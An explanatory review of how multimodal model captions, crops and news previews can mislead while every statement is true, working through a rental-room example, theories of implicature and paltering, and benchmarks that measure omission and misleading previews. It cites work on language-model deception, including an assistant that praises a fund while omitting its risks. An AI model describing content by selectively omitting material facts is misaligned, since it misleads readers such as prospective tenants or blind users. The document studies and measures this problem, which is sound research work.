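# Accurate but misleading captions, crops and summaries from multimodal models

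## How a true description can mislead

A description can leave its reader with a false belief even when every statement in it is true, because of what it selects, stresses or omits. Captions written by vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text, can mislead in this way. People use these models to caption photographs, describe pictures for blind readers and summarise illustrated articles, and related software crops pictures to fit a page or a phone screen. Much of the research on the models' errors concerns hallucination, which means a statement in the output that the image or source does not support, such as a mention of a dog in the caption of a photograph that contains no dog.

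### From picture to text

Most current models turn a picture into text in roughly the same way. A neural network called an image encoder divides the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A smaller component translates those lists into the form in which a language model represents words. The language model then writes the caption one word or word fragment at a time, computing at each step how probable every possible next fragment is, given the image, the user's instruction and the words so far. No step goes through a list of what the picture contains, so the caption includes only what training has made probable.

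Some selection is unavoidable, because a photograph supports far more true statements than anyone would read. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crowd at a sports ground, which people are more likely to caption "at the game today!" than to describe as 37 people standing behind a field. What is worth mentioning depends on what the reader wants to know, and the people who write the captions that models learn from usually do not know who the reader will be. Cropping also leaves out part of the picture, and summarizing leaves out sentences. An omission therefore tells us very little about whether a description is bad.

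### A room to let

Suppose a landlord's photograph of a room to let shows a sofa, a large window, a wooden floor, a lamp, a bookshelf, a plant, a brown water stain on the ceiling, and mould by the window. Caption A omits only the stain and the mould, while Caption B omits only the lamp and the plant. Both captions are true, and each names six of the eight details.

A prospective tenant who reads only Caption A will probably imagine a pleasant, dry room, which the photograph contradicts, and may travel across town to view it or even pay a deposit. A tenant who reads only Caption B will not know about the lamp and the plant, but will have no false belief about whether the room is fit to live in.

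A misleading description meets two conditions. Every statement in it is true of the full image or source, and a reasonable reader who has only the description reaches a conclusion that the full image or source contradicts. For the tenant, the stain and the mould are material facts, meaning facts whose omission changes what the reader concludes or decides. Because a crop contains no statements, the first condition for crops is that everything visible in the crop is also in the original. A crop of the lower half of the room, which leaves out the ceiling and the mouldy corner, meets that condition and misleads the tenant about as much as Caption A does.

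*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for news previews, the headline and image pairs that people see on social media. It compares what a reader would understand from the preview with what they would understand from the whole article, and calls the preview misleading if the difference substantially shifts how the reader perceives the event or its implications. The shift must be substantial because reading any article changes one's understanding somewhat, but it doesn't have to be a contradiction. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article stresses public concern that the operations were too aggressive and affected ordinary immigrants. A reader of that preview may hold a lopsided view without believing anything strictly false. Requiring a contradiction excludes some such cases but makes the remaining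 ones easier to check.

Hallucination fails the first condition, and the usual tests for it will not catch Caption A because all six of the caption's items are in the photograph. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three mechanisms by which language models deceive: fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, which includes misleading implications. They surveyed 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that most address fabrication and that coverage of pragmatic distortion is critically thin.

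A harmlessly brief caption does not meet the second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) distinguishes being ignorant, such as not knowing the capital of Estonia, from being mistaken, such as thinking it is Riga. Caption B only leaves the tenant ignorant of the lamp. Some philosophers count keeping a person from a true belief as deception, but every caption would then be deceptive, and the term would no longer distinguish Caption A from other captions.

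A misleading caption is not necessarily a lie. On the traditional definition, lying means telling another person something the speaker believes is false, with the intention that the other person believe it. Caption A contains no false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Most definitions do not count her answer as a lie, though a minority of philosophers would because it implies that she has not seen him.

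### Why readers take silence for absence

The tenant infers from Caption A that the room is not damp, although the caption does not state this. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) gave the standard account of how people make such inferences. He argued that people treat talk as cooperative and expect one another to follow certain maxims. The first part of his maxim of quantity is that a speaker should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires. A hearer who assumes that the speaker is following this maxim can draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. eCampusOntario's *Chapter 8*, a textbook chapter on pragmatics, gives an example. Aya asks whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litterbox, Bo replies that Raj fed the cat, and Aya infers that the litterbox is still dirty.

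The tenant could reason about Caption A in much the same way. The writer could see what was in the photograph, and the caption is meant to help people judge the room. Damp matters far more to that judgement than a plant does, and the writer mentioned the plant. A writer who saw damp would have mentioned it too, so the tenant could conclude that there is none. Few tenants would spell out this reasoning, but Grice's theory requires only that they could.

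Each of those steps can fail, and an omission is less misleading when one does. If the tenant suspects that the writer saw only a blurred thumbnail, they will infer less from the lack of any mention of the ceiling. They will also infer less from a caption that reads "a room with a sofa", since nobody would take it for a full list of what is there. If this is right, adding harmless detail can make an omission more misleading, because a reader who is given six true details will be more confident that nothing else was worth mentioning.

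Readers of captions have little choice but to draw conclusions from what a caption leaves out. Kamath and colleagues point out that people seldom write down what a picture does not contain, and that it would be odd to caption a photograph of a dog and a cat "there are no parrots". They estimate that real negations occur in about 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of images and text from the web that developers use to train models. A caption for a room that really was dry would almost never include the words "no mould", so it would look like Caption A.

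Readers interpret an omission according to what they expected to be told. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job, and praises only the student's English and attendance at tutorials. The reader notices that the reference doesn't praise the student's philosophy and concludes, as the teacher intends, that the student is no good at it. The tenant expected to be warned about any defects, so he or she concludes that the room has none, without noticing that anything was left out. Grice wrote that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is in some cases "liable to mislead", and that what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implies is false.

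A dealer who buys second-hand furniture might read the same captions to find out what is in the room. The dealer expects a list of objects, which Caption A supplies. It leads to no false conclusion that matters to the purchase, because the dealer isn't using it to learn about the ceiling. Caption B is riskier for this reader, who may conclude from it that there is no lamp to buy. Whether a description misleads depends on the reader and the reader's purpose, so a figure for how often models mislead means little unless both are stated.

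Once the reader and the decision are fixed, people and models can largely agree on whether a fact counts for or against a choice. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) contains 160 text-only scenarios in which an institution, such as a bank or a university, presents facts to a person who has a decision to make. Each scenario has six material facts, three that favour what the institution wants and three that count against it, and the same property can be favourable for one recipient and adverse for another. Given the recipient's circumstances, the institution's objective and a single unlabelled fact, a language model matched the researchers' own label for 95% of the 960 facts. The researchers wrote each fact to fall clearly on one side, so ordinary photographs will be messier.

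### Paltering, framing and the question of intent

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. They distinguish it from saying something false and from keeping quiet. In their example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate, Claire, but wants her to think there are others. The recruiter tells her that the job drew more than 100 résumés and that the ten strongest applicants had interviews. Both statements are true, but they lead Claire to overestimate her competition. In a series of negotiation studies, Rogers and colleagues found that people who palter focus on the truth of their words, while the people they mislead focus on the false impression. An evaluation that checks only whether each statement in a caption is true also focuses on the words, and can miss a false impression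 the caption creates.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has faced accusations of fabricating data in other papers and has denied them. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where her four co-authors state who collected which data, three report that Gino helped collect data only for the second pilot study, and the fourth did not know. The concept does not depend on the experiments.

Caption A has the form of a palter because it misleads through six agreeable truths. Whether it is one depends on motive, which Rogers and colleagues include in the concept, and opinions differ on whether models have motives. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to language models, giving the example of an assistant that recommends an investment fund for its strong historical returns and omits the high risks. Liang and colleagues report that Bergstrom and Ogbunu deny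 that AI systems have beliefs in any meaningful sense, but reply that one can look at which outcomes a system prioritises and call that its "effective intent". This convention is workable, though a critic can fairly say that it redefines "intent".

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Entman writes that communicators' choices may be "conscious or unconscious", so framing does not require a motive. Omission is part of framing, but order and wording also matter. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving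 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when the same programme was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

A caption of the room could do something similar while including all eight facts. "Bright room with large window, wooden floor, sofa, bookshelf, lamp and plant; some discolouration to ceiling and window surround" refers to both the stain and the mould, but a tenant could easily read it without thinking of damp. How far it would mislead tenants would need to be tested. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody, because readers bring their own habits of interpretation. An experienced tenant, for example, may know what "some discolouration" usually means.

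Lying, as traditionally defined, and paltering require intent, but framing does not. Grice's account of implicature, the thing a speaker implies, falls in between. The reader need only presume that the speaker is cooperating, but Grice's full definition also includes a condition about what the speaker thinks. If a model has no thoughts, then strictly speaking its captions implicate nothing, though a reader can still draw a false conclusion from them. "Mislead" is the right verb for this because philosophers who reserve "deceive" for deliberate acts use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

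Researchers can therefore test whether Caption A misleads without settling the dispute over intent. They need only the photograph, the caption and some evidence of what a reader believes afterwards. Giannouris and colleagues explicitly take this approach, recording how a model's presentation of fixed facts changes when its instructions include an institution's goal and making no inference about its private beliefs. Intent, or at least the cause of the omission, still matters for assigning blame or choosing a remedy, because a model that failed to detect the mould has a different fault from one that detected it and left it out.

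### Hard cases

Suppose a tenant with a severe plant allergy reads Caption B and wrongly concludes that the room has no plants. Both conditions seem to hold, yet it would be odd to call Caption B misleading when it served every other tenant so well. Grice notes that people often give information without knowing how the recipient will use it, and that a speaker is then presumed to include a detail if it would answer a considerable variety of the questions hearers are likely to have. Damp meets that standard for tenants in general but a pot plant does not, so Caption B is not misleading as a caption for prospective tenants. It becomes misleading if the tenant has mentioned the allergy, because the reasonable reader is now a person with that allergy who expects the answer to take it into account. Similarly, Rogers and colleagues found that people judged a palter morally worse when it answered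 a direct question.

Context can also supply what a caption omits. If the advertisement puts Caption A next to a line that reads "ceiling and window wall need damp treatment, rent reduced", the tenant is not misled. Grice would say that the context has cancelled the implicature. A heading such as "Furniture included" above Caption A might do the same by showing that the list was never meant to cover defects. A caption should therefore be judged together with everything else the reader takes in, which differs between readers. A blind tenant who relies on Caption A as the photograph's alternative text can be misled even when a sighted tenant can see the mould in the photograph. Putting the missing fact one click away does not help much. Li and colleagues cite a finding that people share more than 75% of links on social media without clicking on them first, which suggests that many readers see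 only the preview.

Captions of ambiguous images are harder to judge. Suppose a dark patch by the window might be mould or shadow. A caption that names mould could be false, but if a caption leaves it out and a reader concludes that the room has no mould, we cannot say that the photograph contradicts that belief. Grice's maxims conflict here, since a speaker should be informative but should not state things without adequate evidence, and the usual solution is to be less specific. "Dark marks by the window, possibly mould" is true either way. If the caption doesn't mention the marks at all, a tenant may well conclude that there is nothing by the window to ask the landlord about, and the photograph does contradict that. If the mould is instead behind the sofa, where the camera could not record it, no caption of the photograph is misleading in the sense used here, because the photograph itself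 doesn't show the mould.

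## Benchmarks that count what captions leave out

Measuring how much a caption leaves out takes three steps. Annotators, often with a model's help, list what the image contains. A program then splits the caption into separate claims, which may be single objects ("sofa") or small facts ("the floor is wooden"). Finally, the program matches the claims against the list. A claim that the list does not support counts as a hallucination, and a listed item that the caption does not mention counts as an omission. This gives two figures:

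Precision = true claims in the caption ÷ all claims in the caption

Coverage = listed items that the caption mentions ÷ all listed items

Captions A and B of the rental room have the same precision (6/6) and the same coverage (6/8), although only Caption A misleads a tenant. Even this result assumes that the stain and the mould are on the list, and in several well-known benchmarks they probably would not be.

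### Counting objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure called CHAIR, which *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) and other recent papers still use. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular, and uses a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" onto 80 types of object. It has a special rule for compounds, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The list of what each photograph contains combines object labels with captions that people wrote, because each source misses things that the other includes. CHAIR has two forms:

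CHAIR per mention = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

In one example, a model produced the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph with no bench. One of the three objects it mentions is hallucinated, so CHAIR per mention is 0.33. An older measure, which compares a caption's wording with human-written captions, scored this caption higher than a correct one that mentioned only the woman and the phone.

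CHAIR per mention is 1 minus precision, for objects only. Rohrbach and colleagues left missing objects out of the score because captions are summaries and nobody expects them to name everything. They also cite evidence that human judges care more about correctness than specificity, although blind and partially sighted people differ on whether they prefer correctness or coverage. The 80 object types include couches and potted plants but not stains or mould, so Caption A gets a perfect score of 0, as would a caption that mentioned only the plant. A model can therefore improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, which is a risk when developers try to reduce hallucination with preference optimisation (training on outputs that people or models rated better).

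Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, added a measure of coverage. Their annotators listed every visible object in 1,004 images, including background objects such as carpets and floors. A program extracts the nouns from a model's description and discards any that are not in the benchmark's overall vocabulary of objects, which removes words like "distance" and "side". It then compares the remaining nouns with the list for that image:

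Cover = listed objects that the description mentions ÷ all listed objects in the image

*Tell Models Where to Deviate* (November 2026) still reported Cover and gave the size of the vocabulary as 337 object types. If mould is not one of them, the program discards the word before scoring and Caption B gets no credit for it. The annotators also recorded attributes, such as an object's colour or state, but Cover uses only the objects, so it treats a stained ceiling the same as a clean one.

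Wang and colleagues tested nine models in 2023. MiniGPT-4 covered 63.0% of the listed objects, but 13.6% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated. Qwen-VL covered fewer of the listed objects (49.4%) but also hallucinated less (5.5%). GPT-4V did best on both measures, with 67.1% coverage and a 4.6% hallucination rate, so a model can be accurate without covering less.

Results also depend on how researchers average them. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), AMBER's scores are averages over images, while the original CHAIR pools all the objects in the dataset. Suppose one caption mentions two objects, one of them hallucinated, and another mentions 18 objects, all of them in the image. The hallucination rate is 25% when averaged over images and 5% when pooled.

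### Adding attributes and relations

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PerturboLLaVA*, argue that earlier measures favour short, confident captions and ignore most attributes and relations. Their alternative, HalFscore, uses 1,000 images for which people had written very detailed captions. A language model, GPT-4o, breaks both the human caption and the generated one into triplets such as "clock, on, wall" and "mirror, is, pink". It links the triplets into a graph of concepts for each caption and compares the two graphs. Precision is the share of the generated concepts that match, coverage is the share of the human caption's concepts that match, and the final score combines them:

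HalFscore = 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage)

This is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an accurate caption that mentions very little still scores low. If each of the room's eight details counts as one concept, Captions A and B both score 0.86, while a caption that mentions only the sofa scores 0.22.

The human caption is a weak point because even a detailed one leaves things out. Chen and colleagues describe hallucinations as concepts that contradict the human caption, but their formula doesn't separate these from concepts the human caption fails to mention. If the person who described the room overlooked the mould, Caption B could get a lower precision score for reporting it.

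Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, partly avoid this problem. They mark each claim in the human caption as supported, contradicted or missing in the generated one. They label a sentence in the generated caption generic if it neither supports nor contradicts any of those claims. Across six models and 198 images, generic sentences made up, on average, 10% of the first quarter of a caption and 28% of the last quarter. Some of these sentences give correct details that the human caption lacks, and others are filler, such as a remark that the atmosphere is calm and pleasant. A remark like that at the end of Caption A could add to the tenant's false impression without contradicting anything on the list.

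### Answering questions from the caption alone

Researchers can also test a caption by giving it to a language model that cannot see the image and asking the model questions about the image. *CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is the densest benchmark of this kind. It divides 346 images into 1,868 regions, including background regions such as sky and walls. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a structured description of each region, and then Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrote multiple-choice questions about it. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, three annotators spent 200 hours checking the questions against the images. The final set has 25,650 questions, or about 74 per image.

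Each model under test receives the instruction "Please describe this image in detail." A second language model, the judge, reads only the resulting caption and answers the questions, choosing among four answers and a fifth option for facts that the caption does not settle. Huang and colleagues report three main figures:

Overall accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

Effective accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions the judge chose to answer

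CapProbe coverage = questions the judge chose to answer ÷ all questions

Overall accuracy is the product of the other two measures. CapProbe counts a question as covered even if the judge answered it wrongly, so overall accuracy is closer to coverage as defined at the start of this section. The table shows five of the 13 models.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Effective accuracy | CapProbe coverage | Tokens per caption | Mean density |
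|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.72% | 93.27% | 73.68% | 561 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.07% | 93.23% | 67.65% | 433 | 1.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.42% | 93.38% | 58.28% | 349 | 1.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.47% | 93.93% | 50.54% | 222 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 34.41% | 94.46% | 36.43% | 173 | 2.55 |

Effective accuracy was between 92.7% and 94.5% for all 13 models, so the captions differed mainly in how many questions they answered. Even the captions from the top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, left about a quarter of the questions unanswered. Models did worst on questions about counts, camera features such as viewpoint, and attributes such as colour and texture. They did better on objects and the overall scene. This pattern is bad for the tenant, because a water stain is an attribute of a ceiling rather than an object that a model would normally name.

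Density measures how much correct information a caption carries for its length. It is the caption's overall accuracy, as a fraction, divided by its number of tokens (words or word fragments) and multiplied by 1,000. Mean density averages this over all the images. Captions from GPT-5.5 supplied about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy per token, compared with 0.13 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o had the highest mean density of the five models but the lowest coverage, so density should not be read as a measure of quality. A short caption can use its few tokens on the facts that are easiest to state, and the formula gives as much credit for a minor detail, such as a lamp, as for an important one, such as mould.

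The absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. Gemini's overall accuracy was 69% with the standard judge, 43% with a smaller model from the same family, and 78% with a small Llama model, which probably guessed more readily. The top three models ranked in the same order with all three judges. Gemini also helped write the questions, so they may suit the kind of detail in its own captions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and have not yet tested the models on questions from an independent source.

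A more basic problem is that the judge and a tenant interpret omissions differently. The judge is told to use only what the caption states and to choose the fifth option when the caption doesn't answer the question. Asked about the condition of the ceiling in Caption A, it should answer that it cannot tell. The tenant, who assumes that any problem would have been mentioned, would say that the ceiling is fine. CapProbe records the question as unanswered, just as it would a question about the lamp in Caption B.

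*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes slightly closer to the tenant's way of reading. The benchmark has 33,027 questions about 657 images, and it scores a wrong answer lower than no answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and "cannot answer" earns slightly more than a random guess would on average, which is 0.30 for a question with four options. However, yes/no questions have no "cannot answer" option. If a question asked whether there was mould by the window, a judge with only Caption A would have to answer yes or no, and "no" would count as wrong. The final score mixes such answers with errors caused by false statements in the caption, so it is not a rate of misleading descriptions either.

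### Omitted events in video

In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured omission and hallucination separately, using videos to which they had added an event that did not belong. They started with 1,000 videos, each with at least four annotated events, and inserted clips from other videos. Each clip was between an eighth and a half as long as the original video. They used clips of high, medium and low similarity to the original and placed them at the start, middle or end, which produced nine versions of each video and 9,000 in total.

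A language model then split each generated caption into events and compared these with the annotations. The hallucination rate is the share of a caption's events that did not happen or that the caption misdescribes. The omission rate is the share of the original video's events that the caption leaves out, and a third rate is the share of the inserted events that it leaves out. All three are averages over captions.

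Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model tested, had a hallucination rate of 9.7% and omitted 15.3% of the original events and 19.1% of the inserted ones. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 13.6% and omitted 26.3% of the original events and 40.1% of the inserted ones. A benchmark that measured only hallucination would have rated the versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters equal, at 22.3%, although the smaller one omitted 37.3% of the original events and the larger one 20.2%.

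Lee and colleagues attribute many of these errors to a preference for coherent stories. To test this, they showed three models the inserted clip alone and then as part of the longer video, and all three omitted it more often in the longer video. For LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the omission rate rose from 68% to 83%. However, the models received eight frames of the clip alone and only one within the longer video, which may explain the increase. The rates also give every event the same weight. In one of the paper's examples, a caption of a vacuum cleaner commercial omits a scene with a noise meter, which may matter a great deal to someone choosing a quiet machine.

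### Weighting facts by importance

An obvious remedy is to give some facts more weight than others. Suppose the stain and the mould each have a weight of 5 and the other six details each have a weight of 1. Caption A mentions only the six ordinary details and scores 6/16. Caption B mentions four ordinary details and both defects, and scores 14/16. The choice of 5 is arbitrary, but any weight above 1 puts Caption B ahead. With a weight of 2, the scores are 6/10 and 8/10.

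The ranking is much more sensitive to which facts get the extra weight. For the second-hand furniture dealer, the sofa, lamp and bookshelf might each have a weight of 5 and everything else a weight of 1. Caption A then scores 18/20 and Caption B 14/20. Neither set of weights is wrong, since the tenant and the dealer want the caption for different purposes.

Several benchmarks already use weights, but most of them reflect how prominent a fact is, or what type of fact it is, rather than what would happen if a reader did not know it. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *OACap*, divide the facts about a video into core facts, which a caption needs in order to preserve the main content, and support facts, which add detail. Annotators make this division and the core facts receive their weights before anyone scores a caption, which prevents researchers from adjusting the weights to favour a particular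 model. The score is:

0.8 × harmonic mean of precision and core coverage + 0.2 × support coverage

In the room example, this formula's scores depend heavily on which facts the annotator chooses as core. An annotator asked for the main content of the photograph might well choose the sofa, the window and the floor. Captions A and B would then both score 0.92, because each mentions all three core facts and three of the five support facts. An annotator thinking of tenants might choose the stain and the mould instead, which would give Caption A 0.20 and Caption B 0.93.

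Shi and colleagues tested their score by deleting facts from captions of 300 short videos. The average score fell from 0.929 to 0.884 when they deleted core facts and to 0.904 when they deleted support facts. The formula therefore works as intended, but as they note, the test does not show whether people would agree with the scores.

Hu and colleagues weight facts by type, giving 2 to a visual detail, 1.5 to an interaction, and 1 to an object or the general setting. The brown stain on the ceiling would probably get the same weight as the wood of the floor. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a more flexible approach, in which a language model scores the importance of each fact in a caption from 1 to 5. That could work for the room if the model was told the reader was a prospective tenant, but not if it wasn't told.

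*Focus Where It Counts* (2026) proposes a score that rewards a model for naming objects to people with low vision in order of how much the objects stand out (their salience). This seems sensible for someone who wants to know quickly what is in front of them. It would be less useful to a blind tenant who needs to know about a small patch of mould, because the patch does not stand out.

Weights can also come from how the caption will be used. Yang and colleagues worked with experts to list the kinds of information that matter in four areas, including documents and online shopping, and based their questions on those lists. Even for strong commercial models, scores were 9% to 16% lower when the text-only judge answered from a model's caption than when the model itself answered from the image. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, go further and tie the count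 to a single question. They ask a model to fill in a missing word in a sentence about an image. Human annotators mark which visual cues bear on the answer, and coverage is the share of those cues that the sentence already mentions. In effect, each relevant cue has a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0.

This approach requires the person setting the weights to know the question in advance, which is often impossible. *CUE-Mem* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to answer questions about a user's old photographs from stored captions. A brief caption of a desk mentions colour cards, fabric samples and a pen, but not the magazine at the edge of the picture. Nothing about the photograph suggests that the magazine matters, but a later question is about which magazine the user owns. The model guessed wrongly from the brief captions and answered correctly from detailed captions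 that included the title.

The prospects are better for a common use like letting a room. Giannouris and colleagues found that a language model could usually classify a fact as favourable or adverse when given the recipient's circumstances, so it might at least identify the room's defects. Deciding that mould counts five times as much as a lamp is harder, and the most direct way to set that weight would be to measure how much each fact changes tenants' decisions.

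Even with good weights, a caption's score does not show whether it misleads. With the tenant's weights, "a room with a sofa" scores 1/16, well below Caption A, but it is probably less misleading because it says so little. The caption that mentions "some discolouration to ceiling and window surround" could still mislead, though it would score 16/16 if the matching program accepted that vague phrase as a match for the stain and the mould. Coverage, weighted or not, measures how much of a list a caption omits, but whether the omission misleads depends on what readers infer from the words that remain.

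This may help to explain why there seems to be no direct figure for how often captions of ordinary photographs are true but misleading. A search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none, though it did not cover news reports or the wider web. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest figure, which is for false statements. Annotators corrected long captions that Gemini 3 Pro had written, and found at least one error in 26% of the captions of 200 photographs of natural scenes. The rate was much higher for some other kinds of image, reaching 90% for film posters. The researchers chose images likely to cause hallucinations, so the rate for typical photographs may be lower. Some of the 74% of natural-scene captions in which annotators found no errors may still mislead, but the annotators were not asked what a reader would conclude.

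## Studies of what readers conclude

Researchers can test whether a description misleads by comparing what people believe after reading it with what others believe after seeing the full image or source. For the rental room, one group of tenants would read only the caption, another would see the photograph, and both would estimate how likely the room is to have a damp problem. The groups must contain different people, because someone who has seen the mould can no longer judge the caption alone. A third group, told only that there is a room to let, would make the same estimate to show what tenants assume before they read anything.

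The percentages in this table are made up to illustrate the calculation.

| What the tenants see | Average estimate that the room is damp | Gap (points) | Misleading effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 20% | 75 | 0 |
| "A room with a sofa" | 19% | 76 | +1 |
| Caption A (omits the stain and the mould) | 5% | 90 | +15 |
| Caption B (omits the lamp and the plant) | 90% | 5 | −70 |
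| The photograph | 95% | 0 | −75 |

Gap = distance between a group's estimate and the photograph group's estimate

Misleading effect = gap with the description − gap with no description

Caption A moves the tenants' beliefs further from what the photograph shows, and Caption B moves them most of the way towards it. The short caption, "a room with a sofa", leaves the tenants ignorant. Judged only by the gap between their beliefs and the photograph, it would look nearly as bad as Caption A, but almost all of that gap existed before they read anything.

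Asking tenants about damp makes them think about it, which may undo the effect the researchers want to measure. The researchers could first ask for a general account of the room's condition, or mix the question about damp with others about noise and light. They also have to decide how large an effect counts as misleading and which beliefs to ask about, since a furniture dealer would need different questions from a tenant.

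### Simulated readers of news previews

Li and colleagues built MM-Misleading, the largest test of this kind discussed here. They used language models instead of human readers, and written impressions instead of probabilities. The benchmark contains 6,000 news previews, each with an image and a one-sentence headline, with 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The previews come from VisualNews, an existing collection of news articles and photographs, and cover ten topics such as politics, crime and the environment. A filter removed previews that only describe a place or an object and kept those that would make a reader wonder what had happened, why, or what would happen next.

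The labelling has three stages. First, a model receives only the preview (the image and headline), is told to act as an average news reader, and describes the content and the event it infers. Next, it does the same with the text of the article. Finally, the model receives the preview, the article and both impressions, and decides whether the preview is misleading. A preview counts as misleading if the article would significantly correct, restrict or overturn the reader's impression of the kind of event, its current status, its cause, who was responsible or how severe it was. If the article only adds detail, the preview is not misleading.

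One of the clearest examples is a preview about David Kato, a Ugandan gay rights activist. The headline states that Kato was murdered after winning an injunction that stopped a newspaper from publishing the names of gay people. The order of events is correct and the headline gives no cause, but a reader will probably conclude that Kato was killed because of the injunction or his activism. According to the article, the police had arrested a suspect and attributed the killing to a personal dispute, though activists doubted the police account.

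GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the previews independently. They agreed on just over 84%, and Li and colleagues discarded the rest. Discarding these previews makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes many of the borderline cases that a detector would encounter in practice. Human annotators accepted 95% of the simulated impressions of previews, 96% of those of articles and 94% of the final labels. The annotators also largely agreed with one another on the labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

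These checks are weaker than they sound because the annotators could see the preview, the article, the model's two impressions and its verdict when they marked whether they agreed. People who have just read an article may find it hard to tell what they would have thought from the headline alone, and a plausible verdict may sway them. A stricter check would have asked one group of people to write down their impressions after seeing only the preview.

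One disagreement among the annotators shows how much the result depends on the reader. The headline described members of the Turkish military standing guard in Taksim Square in Istanbul, and the article was about the failed coup of 2016. The model and some of the annotators interpreted the preview as showing soldiers keeping order, and labeled it misleading. A dissenting annotator immediately connected the picture with the coup, and so was not misled.

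The method also has no comparison group like the tenants who see no description, so it can mistake ignorance for error. In another example, an article about how candidates in both parties were using public anger at Wall Street has a headline about Bernie Sanders campaigning in Columbia, South Carolina. The headline is labeled "misleading" because a reader would expect a story about a routine campaign stop. But Sanders was campaigning there, so the reader would be mistaken only about the subject of the article, not about the event.

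This may happen often because the texts used as headlines are photo captions. *Seeing Through Deception* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a related benchmark by an overlapping team, describes the VisualNews texts as captions that accompany the news images. A photo caption usually explains the photo, whereas a headline is supposed to convey the article's main point, so captions will tend to miss that point more often than real headlines do.

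### How well models detect misleading previews

Li and colleagues gave eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a test set of 500 misleading and 500 non-misleading previews, each with its full article. Recall on misleading previews is the share of those 500 that a model identified as misleading, and recall on non-misleading previews is the share of the other 500 that it identified as non-misleading.

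| Model | Accuracy | Recall on misleading previews | Recall on non-misleading previews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Llama3-VL-11B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

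Qwen3-VL-8B missed 58% of the misleading previews even though it had the article that contradicted them. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B missed 24%. LLaVA-7B judged no preview misleading, so its accuracy was 0.50 even though it detected nothing. The two "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, caught more misleading previews than most models did, but they also wrongly flagged about a third or more of the previews that weren't misleading. Li and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OMGuard, that matched the accuracy of the largest model.

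Part of the smaller models' difficulty is inferring what a reader would think. When Li and colleagues replaced Qwen3-VL-8B's own impressions of the preview and the article with ones written by GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose by 13 percentage points. The larger models' accuracy barely changed, so they seem to form adequate impressions but fail to recognize that the difference between them matters.

Some of the misses are also debatable. One headline says that Lila Tretikov recognised concerns about using machines to automate human tasks, but the article is about Tretikov's appointment as executive director of Wikipedia and the controversy it caused. Qwen3-VL-235B classified the article as adding to the reader's impression without overturning it. The benchmark counts this as an error because the preview omits the main event, but the answer is defensible under the labelling rule.

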